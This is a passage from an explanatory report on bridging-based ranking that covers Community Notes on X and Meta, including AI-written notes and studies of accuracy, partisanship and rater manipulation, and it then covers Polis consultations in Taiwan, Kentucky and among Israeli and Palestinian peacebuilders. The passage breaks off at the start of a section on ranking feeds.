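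AI writers could partly reduce the delay. A post typically reaches the largest of X's lists about three hours after it appears, and in R Street's data a note then took about six hours to get a verdict, whether a person or an AI wrote it. The total of roughly nine hours is better than 18, but half of the reposts have usually happened by then. The studies of sharing used data from before AI writers existed, so they don't measure the effect of the extra notes.

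X is also testing Collaborative Notes, which people and software write together. According to *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026), a language model drafts a note on a flagged post, and human raters can score it and suggest revisions.

### Who controls the AI notes

*I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (DiResta, 2026) gives an outsider's account of building an AI note writer for the 2026 US elections. DiResta, who has studied election rumours for years, approved each note before submitting it. Many state and local government websites block automated visitors, so the bot often had to wait for a journalist or fact-checker to repeat what an official had already published.

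The other obstacle was getting raters on both sides to agree, and writing notes faster does not help when one side rejects the correction. During the count in the Los Angeles mayoral election, influencers used changing vote totals on a news agency's website as evidence of fraud against the candidate Spencer Pratt. The agency, the governor and law enforcement officials all disputed the claim. People and AI systems both proposed notes, but none passed.

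DiResta also found that X itself runs the six accounts that dominate AI note writing. X's stated principle is that users, not the platform or an AI, decide which notes appear. Raters still decide, and Miller and colleagues stress that the Community Writer uses only the public interface and obeys the same limits as everyone else. But X's software now chooses the subject and wording of about half the corrections people see on X. It selects posts by how likely raters are to approve a note, so it will tend to pass over those on which the two sides are unlikely to agree. That saves raters' time but could also widen the gap on divisive subjects.

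### Meta's programme

Meta ended its partnership with professional fact-checkers in the United States in 2025 and introduced its own Community Notes on Facebook, Instagram and Threads. *Meta Brings Community Notes to LatAm Without Showing What Success Looks Like* (Mündges, 2026) examines the few totals Meta has released. After a year and a half, Meta counted more than 1.4 million contributors and 50,000 notes, and said that over 200 million people in the US saw a note in July 2026.

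Mündges, who represents a network of European fact-checkers, contrasts the 50,000 notes with the 49 million items that carried fact-check labels on Meta's platforms in the EU in 2025. The comparison is less damning than it sounds, because software copied each label onto duplicates of the same claim, so people checked far fewer claims than that. But the copying was useful, since it dealt with repeated falsehoods at once, whereas contributors have to write and rate a new note for every copy.

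Meta also used to reduce the reach of posts that fact-checkers had rated false, but it does not do this for posts with notes. The company once claimed that labels and reduced reach together cut later sharing by about 80%. That is more than the 61.2% that Chuai and colleagues found for notes on X, although the 80% is Meta's own figure.

The US midterm elections of November 2026 were the first nationwide vote under the new system. Mantzarlis (2026), in *Meta’s election Community Notes caught politicians — but weren’t always fact checks*, collected 6,519 notes that Meta displayed in the month before the vote. About a quarter of them (1,669) concerned US politics. Some corrected politicians, whose posts Meta's professional fact-checkers had not been allowed to rate. Many others offered unnecessary context or opinion rather than a correction, even though they had won approval from both sides.

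Meta told Mantzarlis that it publishes an average of 240 notes a day. That is similar to X, where about 200 notes a day reached "Helpful" status worldwide between January 2024 and June 2026, according to Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues' figures. But Meta's platforms have far more users, so a typical post there is presumably much less likely to carry a note.

Outsiders can't check much beyond this. Meta's public page lists about 40 notes from the previous 24 hours, and Mantzarlis built the larger collection from a data feed behind that page. In March 2026 the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, said that Meta had promised to publish data "on par" with X's. The Board took this to include the text of all notes, their ratings and their status histories. Meta had published none of these by the election and declined to comment on its plans. Without them, outsiders can't work out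 what share of proposed notes appears, how long notes take to appear, how many later disappear or whether they reduce sharing.

In September 2026, Meta began testing the system in sixteen Spanish-speaking countries in Latin America. During the test, the public cannot see any notes, and professional fact-checking continues. As Mündges points out, Meta has not said what result would persuade it to keep the fact-checkers.

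## Whether agreement across sides selects accurate notes

Community Notes publishes notes that raters on both sides find helpful, without checking if the notes are true. Whether they also tend to be accurate depends on the kinds of mistakes raters make.

### Why agreement should favour accuracy

Partisans tend to be too easy on notes that embarrass the other side and too hard on notes that embarrass their own. The two sides therefore err in opposite directions on the same note, so approval from both is less likely to result from either side's bias. David Rand, who studies misinformation, told MIT Sloan that the system could work well if people mostly flagged false posts by their opponents, because the two sides would then be "policing each other's content".

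Suppose contributors propose 200 notes on posts by Republicans, and half of the notes are accurate. Democrats approve 90% of the accurate notes and 70% of the inaccurate ones. Republicans approve 50% and 10%. If each side acts as a single judge and its mistakes are unrelated to the other side's, the results are as follows (all the numbers are invented):

| Who must approve | Accurate notes shown, of 100 | Inaccurate notes shown, of 100 | Accurate share of notes shown |
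|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 90 | 70 | 56% |
| Republicans | 50 | 10 | 83% |
| Both | 45 | 7 | 87% |

Most of the improvement comes from requiring approval from Republicans, who have a reason to object. Approval from Democrats is weak evidence because they approve most notes of this kind, accurate or not. Requiring both sides to approve also keeps 55 of the 100 accurate notes from appearing. The actual rule is looser and uses something closer to an average of the two sides' approval, but the same reasoning applies.

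### How agreement can mislead

The argument fails if both sides make the same mistake. Suppose a post correctly reports that burglaries in a city fell last year, and a note calls it misleading and links to a news story about one break-in. If people on the left and the right both think crime is rising, the note can easily pass.

An accurate note can fail to appear because one side rejects its claim. Suppose a post blames a power cut on a wind farm, and a note links to the grid operator's finding that a storm brought down a line. If opponents of wind power don't trust the operator and rate the note unhelpful, it won't be shown. Accurate notes can also be blocked when people divide by trust in institutions instead of by party, a split that the model's single axis doesn't capture.

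Raters may also vote strategically. One might know that a note is accurate but mark it unhelpful to keep it off her candidate's post until after the election. Another might think a note is wrong but mark it helpful because he expects it to pass, and he can't write notes himself until enough of his ratings have matched the final verdicts.

### Comparisons with experts and fact-checkers

The most favourable result concerns COVID-19 vaccines. In a JAMA study, a team led by the University of California San Diego randomly sampled 205 notes on these vaccines from the year after December 2022. The reviewers included an infectious-disease doctor and a virologist, according to CIDRAP's *X's crowdsourced tool to counter COVID untruths mainly accurate, credible, researchers say*. They judged 97% of the notes entirely accurate, 2% partly accurate and 0.5% inaccurate. ASCP's *Community Notes On X Debunk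 COVID-19 Vaccine Misinformation, Study Finds* (2024) reports that 49% cited highly credible sources and 7% cited low-credibility ones.

Fewer notes passed a test of how they used their sources. In *Beyond the Crowd*, Wu, Fu and colleagues (2025) took 634 English-language health notes that raters had found helpful and had the language model GPT-4.1 compare each note with its sources. About 11% cited sources with little bearing on the post, and another 14% misrepresented their sources, so 75% passed both checks. Two human experts then examined the 89 notes flagged for misrepresentation and found claims that the sources did not support, distorted details, and conclusions broader than the evidence.

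The two results are compatible, because a note can be right and still cite a useless source. One post claimed that 90% of vaccinated people had an irreversible heart condition. Raters approved a note on this post even though the note linked to a page about heart disease that never mentioned vaccines. Wu and colleagues conclude that raters often reward fluent writing over factual rigour, a mistake that both political sides can share.

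The same study comes close to directly testing whether the rule selects better notes. Of 634 health notes that raters had found unhelpful, 44% passed the two checks, compared with 75% of the helpful ones. The difference is substantial, but the comparison leaves out the large majority of notes, which never receive either verdict.

Other comparisons are better evidence about the people who write notes than about the rule that selects them. *Community Notes vs. Snoping* (2023) compared note writers with users who reply to posts with links to professional fact-checks. The two groups rarely covered the same posts, but their majority verdicts agreed on 80.2% of the posts they both covered.

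Allen, Martel and Rand studied the early pilot in *Birds of a feather don't fact-check each other* (2022). They had professional fact-checkers evaluate 57 tweets that contributors had flagged as misleading. According to MIT Sloan, at least one fact-checker agreed with the contributors in 86% of cases. That is a lenient standard, since the other fact-checkers could have disagreed.

Fact-checkers are also an imperfect standard for judging accuracy. *Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026) cites a test in which three professionals rated the same 188 posts and agreed with one another only 59.3% of the time. The posts may have been unusually hard to judge, since they were ones users had asked a chatbot to check. Even so, a crowd that agreed with a fact-checker every time would agree with that fact-checker more often than other fact-checkers do.

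Wack and Warren collected 29,294 posts that users had asked Grok, X's chatbot, to verify in early 2026. Notes appeared on fewer than 2% of the posts that Grok judged accurate, but that figure is low largely because notes appeared on only 3.3% of all the posts. Grok is also an unreliable standard. In the test with 188 posts, an earlier version agreed with a fact-checker 57.9% of the time.

Published notes seem mostly accurate, at least on health, and better than the notes raters reject. There is less evidence for notes on political claims, where bridging matters most.

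### Party loyalty and whose posts get notes

Allen, Martel and Rand found that contributors' politics strongly predicted their ratings. Contributors were more likely to challenge posts by political opponents and to rate notes from their own side as helpful. Bridging is meant to correct this bias, so this finding does not by itself show that the published notes are biased.

*Hyperactive Minority Alter the Stability of Community Notes* (2026) finds that the people who rate most often are selective about what they rate and substantially more polarised than others. Bridging depends on people who will sometimes approve a correction of their own side, and the most frequent raters may be the least willing to do so.

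Published notes appear more often on Republicans' posts than on Democrats'. Renault, Mosleh and Rand examined 218,382 English-language notes written between January 2023 and June 2024 in *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation* (2025). Posts by Republicans received 60% of the proposed notes and 70% of those rated helpful, or 2.3 times as many helpful notes as posts by Democrats. The gap was widest on health, where Republicans had written 82% of the posts with helpful notes.

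The researchers found that Republicans did not outnumber Democrats in a random sample of posts on X, so the gap isn't simply due to Republicans posting more. More notes were proposed on Republicans' posts, which could be because Democrats outnumbered Republicans among contributors, but the bridging rule should then have narrowed the gap, and it widened instead. Raters found 10.4% of the notes on Republicans' posts helpful, compared with 6.8% of those on Democrats' posts.

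Renault and colleagues conclude that Republicans share more misleading posts and that biased fact-checkers can't explain the difference. However, the size of the gap in notes also depends on how willing each party is to accept corrections of its own side. Suppose each party shares 100 false posts, each with an accurate note. If Republicans accept 14 of the notes on their side's posts and Democrats accept 6 on theirs, 2.3 times as many notes will appear on Republican posts, even though the parties were equally misleading.

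Chuai and colleagues found that notes on left-leaning authors' posts lose their status more often, which is weak evidence of such a difference. But earlier studies using fact-checkers and ratings of news sources also found that Republicans shared more misinformation, so a real difference in sharing probably explains much of the gap. The figure of 2.3 is still not a reliable measure of that difference.

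### Posts that divide people

A note on a divisive post needs approval from the people the post divides. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2026) studied the consequences of this requirement in *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes*, using all 1.9 million notes written by March 2025.

They first checked whether the model's axis corresponds to politics outside the United States. In each of 13 countries, they used a user's place in the country's main political divide to predict which side of the axis the notes on that user's posts would fall on. The predictions scored 0.81 on average, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, so the model seems to find a real divide in each country.

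For four elections, the researchers compared notes about the election with all notes from the same weeks:

| Election | Election notes published | All notes published |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 2024 | 6.9% | 14.7% |
| United Kingdom, 2024 | 8.2% | 10.9% |
| France, 2024 | 12.8% | 16.8% |
| Germany, 2025 | 8.6% | 11.9% |

The American rate was less than half the overall rate, while the European rates were about a quarter below it. Notes seldom appeared on posts by the most divisive accounts. Among posts for which contributors had proposed notes, a note appeared on about 3% of Elon Musk's and under 0.1% of those by Kamala Harris's campaign.

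Bouchaud and Ramaciotti describe this as under-moderation by design. The term is fair if notes about elections are as good as other notes, but we can't tell that from publication rates alone. During campaigns, people write notes that merely argue with a politician, and a good rule would not publish those notes.

Other evidence suggests that users never see some accurate notes. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) cites a study of misleading posts for which contributors had proposed accurate notes. On 74% of those posts, the note was never shown to users.

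Science Feedback's *Despite Community Notes, most content reviewed by fact-checkers in Europe goes unaddressed* followed 894 posts that fact-checkers in 22 countries had found false or misleading around the 2024 European Parliament elections. Only 11.7% carried a note or another warning label, 68.8% showed no sign of any action, and the rest had disappeared from X. The agreement rule may not explain all of this inaction, because some of the posts may never have had a proposed note.

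Community Notes also can't reassure people who doubt an accurate post. Contributors can write notes saying that a post is not misleading, but X does not display them. It stopped giving these notes a status in March 2022, after raters often said that such posts needed no note. It later resumed rating them, but they still can't become "Helpful". X says it plans to change this.

The omission matters because people often doubt things that are true. Grok gave users in Wack and Warren's study a clear verdict on some posts, and it judged 51.4% of those posts true. Contributors had written 2,981 notes defending posts in the sample, but ordinary readers saw none of them.

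### Pressure to agree

Contributors earn the right to write notes when their ratings match the final verdicts, and can lose it if three of their last five notes end up "Not Helpful". Alimohammadi and colleagues argue that these rules, which Twitter introduced in September 2022, push people in the minority to vote with the majority.

After the change, the share of raters on the smaller side of the axis fell from 41.6% to 36.2%, and those who remained there moved closer to the middle. Among 1,202 people who were active both before and after, the correlation between how well a note matched their viewpoint and how they rated it fell from 0.79 to 0.53. Controversial posts received fewer notes than uncontroversial ones after the change.

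These shifts could also mean that people began judging notes more on their merits and less by viewpoint, which is what X wants. Other events may also have affected the ratings, since Musk bought Twitter a few weeks after the rule change and the system soon opened to users around the world. Established raters shifted more than newcomers, which fits the theory that the rule changed their behaviour, but does not show whether they became more strategic or more fair-minded.

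If they did become more strategic, the case for bridging is weaker, because it relies on the two sides judging notes independently. In the example with 200 notes, if Republicans copied the Democrats' verdicts, requiring both sides to approve a note would let through 90 accurate notes and 70 inaccurate ones, the same as asking Democrats alone.

### Organised raters and honest errors

Coordinated accounts can create a false appearance of agreement. *Gaming Consensus* (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) used real data from X to estimate how vulnerable the core model of Community Notes is to this. Among notes with scores below the median and at least ten ratings, up to 10.7% could have crossed the publication threshold with fewer than ten coordinated ratings. The study tested the core model without X's additional checks, and four of the seven researchers work on Community Notes.

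Organised raters could also block good notes. In simulations by Truong and colleagues, a hostile minority of 5–20% of raters could keep targeted notes from appearing.

The simulated system made many mistakes even when all the raters were honest. It withheld only 1.3% of the helpful notes when every rater judged every note, but more than 40% when ratings were as sparse as they are on X. When the notes were highly polarised, almost 80% of those it published were unhelpful. The checks on real health notes gave much better results, so this worst case probably doesn't describe X as a whole. The finding that sparse ratings hide good notes is more believable because it fits what researchers have observed on the platform.

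### Defences and proposed remedies

X delays unstable notes, ignores raters with poor records, and looks for groups of accounts that repeatedly rate the same notes together. Selvam and colleagues report that X has also added protections against the manipulation they studied.

Ignoring raters who often disagree with the outcome removes some saboteurs, but it also gives honest raters a reason to conform. In the simulations, this filter stopped working once about 12% of raters were hostile, because there were then enough of them to change the outcomes, and their ratings no longer looked unusual.

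Alimohammadi and colleagues propose weighting raters by how predictable they are instead of by how often they agree with the majority. A rater counts for more if her votes stay close to the scoring model's predictions, which already allow for her leniency and viewpoint. Someone who regularly disagrees with most people can therefore keep her influence. Each rater's weight is one divided by the square of her typical error, so a rater with an error of 0.1 gets nine times the weight of one with an error of 0.3.

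This method predicted unseen ratings better than X's own method, but better predictions don't necessarily mean more accurate notes. For example, a partisan who votes down every correction of her party is predictable. The model discounts the part of her votes that her viewpoint explains, but it would still treat her as a reliable rater.

Choosing which notes each person rates might help more. In Truong and colleagues' simulations, both kinds of error became less common when raters mostly judged notes from the other side. X lets people choose which notes to rate, but it could ask them to rate particular ones instead. Wu and colleagues propose a separate check that a note's sources are relevant and support it, before anyone considers whether the note is helpful. This would address an error that can't be detected from agreement between left and right.

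### How strict the rule should be

X sets the publication threshold and the model's penalties, which determine how much disagreement a note can draw and still be shown. A looser rule would show more notes, both accurate and inaccurate. In the example with 200 notes, if approval from either side were enough, readers would see 95 of the 100 accurate notes, but also 73 of the 100 inaccurate ones.

There is a good case for strictness, because a wrong note can discredit an accurate post, and people would have less reason to trust notes if they often saw bad ones. ISD's *The trust consensus paradox* finds that notes are widely trusted across the political spectrum, but that the features that earn this trust also limit the system on polarising subjects.

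Withholding a good note can also do harm beyond leaving one false post uncorrected. Andreou and Sirivianos cite an experiment in which warnings on some false headlines made the false headlines without warnings seem more accurate. If notes have the same effect, readers may take a missing note as a sign that a post is accurate, and notes are most often missing on the most divisive subjects.

The strict rule is therefore easier to defend on a platform that has another way to deal with contested falsehoods, such as professional fact-checkers. The two can also work together. In the United States, 21.3% of notes citing a professional fact-check were published, according to Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, compared with 12% of notes worldwide. Where Community Notes has replaced fact-checkers, as on Meta's platforms in the United States, a good correction that one side rejects may never reach readers.

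It is hard to say how far X could safely lower the threshold. That depends on how accurate the notes just below it are, and none of these studies compared them with the notes just above it.

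## How Polis finds statements that opposed groups share

Polis, an open-source program for public consultations, sorts people into separate opinion groups and looks for statements that every group tends to accept. Community Notes instead places its raters on a continuous line and looks for notes that people all along it rate well. Governments have mostly used Polis early in a decision, to learn where the public divides and what the opposing groups have in common.

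### A conversation without replies

An organiser posts a question and usually a few opening statements. Participants can then add their own short statements, and the software shows them other people's statements one at a time. They can agree, disagree or pass, but they can't reply. Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021), in *Polis*, explain that the program has no threads because threads let individuals take a conversation off topic. Someone who objects to a statement can only vote against it or write another one for others to vote on.

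With thousands of statements, nobody votes on all of them, so the software has to choose which ones each person sees. It draws them at random, with these weights:

priority = [share agreeing × (1 − share passing) × (1 + extremity) × (1 + 2^(3 − n/5))]²

Here n is the number of votes so far, and extremity measures how strongly a statement separates participants. The last factor is 9 for a new statement and 2 for one with 15 votes. Because the formula squares the result, the new statement is about twenty times as likely to appear, other things being equal. The formula uses agreement among all participants combined, so a statement that only the largest group likes can still be shown often. The software takes groups into account later, when it looks for common ground.

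Organisers can also remove statements. Small and colleagues recommend light moderation to save people's time, but acknowledge that it can introduce bias and that Polis depends on well-meaning moderators.

### From votes to opinion groups

The votes form a table with a row for each participant and a column for each statement. "Agree" counts as 1, "disagree" as −1 and "pass" as 0. The software leaves out anyone with fewer than seven votes and fills each remaining gap with the statement's average. If 30 people agreed with a statement, 10 disagreed and 10 passed, everyone who hasn't seen it gets 0.4 for it.

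The software then reduces the table to two dimensions by principal component analysis, a method that finds the directions in which people's votes differ most. Each participant becomes a point on a map, close to people who voted similarly. The filled-in averages pull people with few votes towards the centre. To correct for this, the software multiplies each person's distance from the centre by the square root of the ratio of all statements to those the person voted on. Someone who voted on 25 of 100 statements ends up twice as far out. Small and colleagues call this correction somewhat ad hoc.

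Finally, a clustering method called k-means divides the map into groups by assigning each person to the nearest group centre. The software tries two, three, four and five groups and picks the number that separates people best. Because it never tries one group, it divides people even when there is no real split between them.

### The score for shared statements

Polis's measure of common ground is called group-informed consensus. For each group, the software estimates the probability that a member would agree with the statement:

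(agree votes + 1) / (all votes + 2)

It then multiplies the estimates for all the groups. Passes count among "all votes", so a statement that leaves people indifferent scores lower. The added 1 and 2 set the estimate at one half when a group hasn't voted yet and stop a few early votes from pushing it to 0 or 1.

Suppose a conversation has one group of 100 people and another of 20, and everyone votes on two statements.

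| | Statement 1 | Statement 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Agree in the group of 100 | 95 | 70 |
| Agree in the group of 20 | 4 | 14 |
| Overall agreement | 82.5% | 70% |
| Estimate for the larger group | 96/102 = 0.94 | 71/102 = 0.70 |
| Estimate for the smaller group | 5/22 = 0.23 | 15/22 = 0.68 |
| Group-informed consensus | 0.21 | 0.47 |

A majority vote would favour statement 1, but statement 2 has more than twice the consensus score. The Computational Democracy Project, the nonprofit that maintains Polis, says in *Group Informed Consensus* that the score is meant to counter the "tyranny of the majority". Even one small group united against a statement can keep that statement's score low.

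According to the same page, the score can vary a lot depending on how the software draws the groups. Suppose most of the other statements in this conversation concern a different issue, and the software divides the 120 people by their votes on that issue instead. Each new group has 60 members, including 10 from the old group of 20. Statement 1 now has 50 supporters in one group and 49 in the other, and its score rises to 0.66. Statement 2 has 42 in each and scores 0.48. Statement 1 now ranks above Statement 2 instead of below it, although nobody has changed a vote. In *Opinion Group*, the Computational Democracy Project acknowledges that there is no single right way to detect the groups.

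The score also doesn't capture shared opposition. If only 5% of each group agree with a proposal, its score is close to zero, even though the groups are nearly unanimous in opposing it. That opposition would show up only if someone submitted the opposite statement.

### Groups or a continuous line

The two systems can rank the same items differently. The simplified Community Notes model averages the two sides' approval rates, so a note with 100% and 45% approval ranks above one with 70% from both sides. Polis multiplies the rates, which reverses the order, with scores of 0.45 and 0.49. Polis therefore penalizes lopsided support more than the averaging model does, but less than a rule that takes the lower of the two rates. For example, Polis ranks a statement with 90% and 50% approval above one with 65% from both sides, while the lower-rate rule would rank it below.

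Fixed groups have the advantage that people can inspect them. An organiser can see how many groups there are, which statements set each one apart and how each voted. But the software has to put everyone in a group, so two people with nearly the same views can end up on opposite sides of a boundary. Placing people along a continuous line avoids this problem.

Polis's two dimensions can capture a second disagreement, such as the one over trust in institutions that the main Community Notes axis misses. But they may still leave out a lot. In the Uber consultation described below, they accounted for 28% of the variation in people's votes.

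A Polis score is mainly useful for ranking statements within one conversation, because it depends on the number of groups. A statement that 70% of every group supports scores about 0.49 with two groups and 0.17 with five. Community Notes, by contrast, can publish every note above a fixed threshold.

### Uber in Taiwan

Polis's best-known use was in Taiwan in 2015. After the Sunflower Movement, a wave of mass protests in 2014, the government asked a community of civic-minded programmers called g0v to build a way of consulting the public. They built vTaiwan, which was first tested on the question of how to regulate Uber, whose drivers carried passengers in private cars.

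Organisers invited taxi drivers, Uber drivers and passengers, and bought Facebook advertisements to reach a wider public. The consultation page, *UberX 自用車載客*, asked people to begin each statement with "I feel" and not to reply to anyone else. It described the aim as finding different groups and shared opinions, not counting how many people held each view.

Small and colleagues report that close to 2,000 people took part, while Shareable's *Open-data Hactivists Help Taipei Craft Regulatory Response to Uber* gives the number as 3,000. After moderation and the seven-vote rule, 1,238 participants and 98 statements remained. The software found two groups, one that supported Uber and one that opposed it.

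Both groups wanted drivers to have liability insurance, put safety first and favoured fair regulation. Agreement depended heavily on wording. Uber's opponents tended to reject the claim that taxi drivers had bad manners but accepted that taxi services could improve. Small and colleagues argue that a poll with fixed questions could easily have missed such distinctions.

The points of agreement helped set the agenda for a public meeting on 27 August 2015, which organisers streamed online. Uber published its own interpretation of the results, noting that 81% of people who had used its service agreed with a statement about its safety, compared with 34% of those who had not. It concluded that it needed to explain its safety measures better.

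The consultation did not end the dispute. In December 2016, the Taipei Times (2016) reported that the transport ministry's three main demands were that Uber accept regulation, pay tax and pay for insurance. Two of these matched principles that both groups had supported on Polis. Uber's *Service Continues* later objected to a new regulation and said the company had no plans to become a taxi operator. The dispute thus continued over whether ride-sharing belonged in the same category as taxis, one of the questions that had divided the groups in 2015.

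Taiwan later used the same process for other subjects, including online alcohol sales and the sharing of sexual images without consent. According to the Computational Democracy Project's *vTaiwan*, the process combines Polis with other tools and in-person meetings, and staff from the agencies that could change the policy must take part. Programmers elsewhere have also written their own versions of the method. *It Takes Three to Converse* (2026), a study of 119 Polis conversations, lists a Brazilian version that ran from 2018 to 2022.

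### A growing county in Kentucky

Warren County, Kentucky, whose main city is Bowling Green, held a much larger consultation from 14 February to 17 March 2025. The county has about 150,000 people and expects to have 233,000 by 2050, and it asked residents what the area should become. *We Asked. You answered*, the public report on the results, counts 7,890 participants and 1,034,868 votes.

About 5% of the population took part, casting an average of 131 votes each. Residents submitted about 4,000 different ideas, so the average participant voted on about 3% of them. A tool from Jigsaw, a unit of Google, used a language model to sort the ideas into topics and draft summaries.

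Doug Gorman, who heads the county government, told the Bowling Green Daily News' *What Could BG Be?* that over 80% of the feedback on redeveloping the riverfront was positive. That overall figure alone can't show whether opposed groups agreed. The *Community Preferences Analysis* (2026) used an index of how evenly support or opposition was spread across clusters of voters. It found broad support for riverfront improvements, more sidewalks, protected farmland and a wider choice of housing. More billboards along the interstate highway were one of the clearest examples of shared opposition.

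Volunteers in eight working groups combined the results with their own ideas. In April 2026 they presented Warren County's governing body with the *BG2050 Strategic Plan* (2026), which has nine priorities, ranging from childcare to riverfront development. The plan mixes the public's votes with the views of local leaders, so it is hard to tell how much difference the votes made.

Nothing in the plan is binding yet. The Warren County Planning Commission's *Summer 2026 Newsletter* (2026) describes it as the basis for a new comprehensive plan, which will guide land use and should be finished by the end of 2027. The commission scheduled more meetings and surveys for the second half of 2026.

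### Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders

The hardest test of bridging in a consultation took place during the war in Gaza. *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (Konya, Thorburn and colleagues, 2025) describes a project that ran from April to July 2024 with the Alliance for Middle East Peace, a network of civil society groups. The project used Remesh, a commercial platform where, as on Polis, people write statements and vote on one another's.

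The organisers treated Israeli Jews, Palestinian citizens of Israel, and Palestinians from the West Bank and Gaza as three groups. Each group first held its own dialogue, and then about 120 people from all three joined a shared one. Because nobody could vote on every statement, software predicted the missing votes.

The team looked for shared statements in two ways. The first scored each statement by its lowest approval rate in any demographic group, which is the strict form of diverse approval. When there are many groups, including some based on age, gender or religiosity, one wrong prediction about a small group can rule out a good statement. The team therefore also used the Community Notes model, which needs no list of groups, and kept statements with a high intercept and a factor near zero. Statements that passed either test went forward in a single pool, so the final results can't show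 which method worked better.

A language model then condensed the chosen statements into a short list, and experts in each language checked the wording. Finally, participants voted on the finished list without any AI predictions. This vote mattered because the software or the experts could have distorted what people meant.

All five demands addressed to world leaders, including an immediate ceasefire with the release of all hostages, won at least 90% support in every group. Five messages to people in the region won at least 84%. A call to end the occupation and the expansion of settlements had the lowest support. The Alliance could use the demands in its lobbying, but no government had agreed to act on them.

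Everyone who took part was already a peacebuilder, so these figures are weak evidence about Israelis and Palestinians in general. Konya and colleagues acknowledge this and call their work a case study, not research. Even so, people who had lost much of their trust in one another were able to agree on something as disputed as settlements.

### Who takes part

People choose whether to join a Polis consultation, and those who do may differ from those who don't. Warren County's consultation stored no demographic data, so nobody can check how well its 7,890 participants represented the rest of the county.

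Group-informed consensus partly answers this objection because it counts each group equally whatever its size, so one camp can't win by bringing more supporters. But the score can't include the views of people who don't take part. If only the mildest opponents of a proposal participate, the proposal will look more widely accepted than it is. Konya and colleagues suggest recruiting a varied group to write and discuss statements, then asking a representative sample about the final list by telephone or in person. This seems a good remedy, though it costs more than sharing a link.

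### Agreement on what everyone already accepts

Konya and colleagues also warn that people on different sides agree more easily on bland or abstract statements than on concrete ones. Ranking by agreement will therefore tend to favour such statements. Warren County's results fit this pattern. Residents broadly wanted more affordable housing, but support became mixed when statements proposed rent regulation, mandates or taxes to pay for it.

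*Probably Approximately Consensus* (2026) adds that a popular opinion may be one that everybody takes for granted and that has little to do with the real dispute. Agreement and importance also differed in the peacebuilders' final vote. Including civil society in peace talks had the highest approval of the five demands, at 94%, while the ceasefire and hostage release had 92%. But when participants ranked the demands, the ceasefire came first by a wide margin.

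Some shared statements do have substance, however, such as support for compulsory insurance for Uber drivers, a specific policy that a government could adopt. Even vague agreement can be useful if officials learn from it that a dispute is about the means and not the goal. Small and colleagues have considered letting participants mark statements as important to them, which would help separate substantive statements from empty ones.

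### Agreement without argument

Some critics doubt that a list of popular statements amounts to consensus. Connor (2026), in *Computing consensus*, argues that Polis creates "illusions of consensus" because people form opinions by interacting with one another, while the software starts from isolated statements. Connor quotes the leader of a Dutch civic association that gave up Polis after one trial. The leader saw no connection between the statements the software identified as common ground, and thought real consensus required people to talk face to face.

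Discussion does seem to add something to voting. *Beyond Polarization* (2026) links changes of opinion after deliberation to people taking up well-reasoned arguments, which Polis gives them little room to make. In the peacebuilders' project, for example, Israeli Jews had said that justifying the attack of 7 October 2023 was unacceptable, and others feared that this would rule out any talk of its causes. Votes on the original statement could have revealed this disagreement but not resolved it. A small group of organisers and participants from both sides discussed the problem and agreed that calling the attack morally right crossed the line, but explaining why it happened did not.

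Defenders can reply that Polis was never meant to be used alone. In Taiwan, it was used to prepare for a meeting, and Warren County's analysts say their results should inform deliberation, not replace it. This reply is reasonable when a discussion follows the vote, but Connor's criticism is much stronger if the organiser stops there.

Polis might also help create the agreement it measures, because participants may see the results while they are still voting, and this could influence them. The Computational Democracy Project's *Criticisms of the Methodology* accepts that this is a fair question, and Small and colleagues wrote in 2021 that no study had yet measured the effect.

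### What carries over to a feed

Polis shows that software can find common ground on a divisive subject from votes alone. It doesn't analyse the text of the statements, so it worked in Chinese without changes. A social media platform could use the same method if it had data on how each side felt about each post.

Social media platforms seldom know whether a user agrees with a post. Polis participants come to discuss a public question, and the software asks them whether they agree with each statement it shows them. People open a feed to see friends, jokes or football, and mostly scroll past posts without reacting. A like may express affection for the person who posted, and the lack of one may mean disagreement, boredom or that the user never noticed the post. To learn whether users agree, a platform would have to ask them or predict their answers.

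A social media feed would also have much less time to collect votes. Warren County collected them for a month, but many posts get most of their attention within hours. With two groups, a post without any votes would score 0.25 regardless of its content.

People also have different motives for writing on Polis than on social media. Small and colleagues say that Polis discourages trolling, but a Polis statement earns its author no followers or money, and nobody can reply to it. Civility on Polis is therefore weak evidence of how people would behave on a feed that rewarded agreement. None of these three consultations compared participants with a control group, so they can't show whether reading statements that both sides support makes people feel warmer towards their opponents.

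## Ways to rank a whole feed for agreement or civility

On Community Notes and Polis, people judge a short text, and everyone sees the same result. To use bridging in a feed, a platform has to work out which users disagree with one another, estimate what they think of each post, and still produce a different list for each user. Some methods reward posts that opposed groups approve of. Others assess the post itself for qualities such as curiosity or contempt, or for a view that people wouldn't expect from its source.

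### What a platform has to work out

A platform could ask users about their politics. Goldberg, Acosta-Navas and colleagues (2024), in *AI and the Future of Digital Public Squares*, expect that the answers would be accurate but that collecting them would raise concerns about privacy and misuse. The platform could instead infer differences from what people write, whom they follow or which news sources they read, but this can pick up differences that aren't political. Software that compares topics would place someone who posts about beekeeping far from someone who posts about Polish cinema. The two may agree on every political question, so a post that they both like hasn't necessarily bridged a political divide.

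Facebook has used World2Vec, a model that turns a person's social network and past activity into a list of numbers, to compare users. Software can then calculate how similar any two people are without labelling either as left or right. Companies have a legal reason to prefer this approach, because European privacy law can require them to disclose what they have inferred about a user's politics if the user asks. But the numbers reflect a person's whole social life on Facebook, including where they live and what language they speak, so the largest differences between users may have little to do with politics.

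Likes are also harder to interpret than ratings of a note, partly because the ranker determines who sees each post. Suppose 1,000 users on the left see a post and 90 like it, while 20 users on the right see it and one likes it. The rates are 9% and 5%, but one more like from the right would double its rate to 10%. Those 20 users are probably not typical of the right either, because an engagement ranker picked them as people it predicted would react to the post. To measure approval properly, the platform would have to show some posts to people who will probably dislike them.

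Finally, a platform has to combine a post's appeal to both sides with what each user cares about, because ranking by that appeal alone would give everyone the same feed. Reordering also can't add posts to the pool of candidates. A user who follows only fierce partisans may have hardly any candidate posts that the other side would like, so some of the methods below insert posts from elsewhere.

### Counting approval and predicting it

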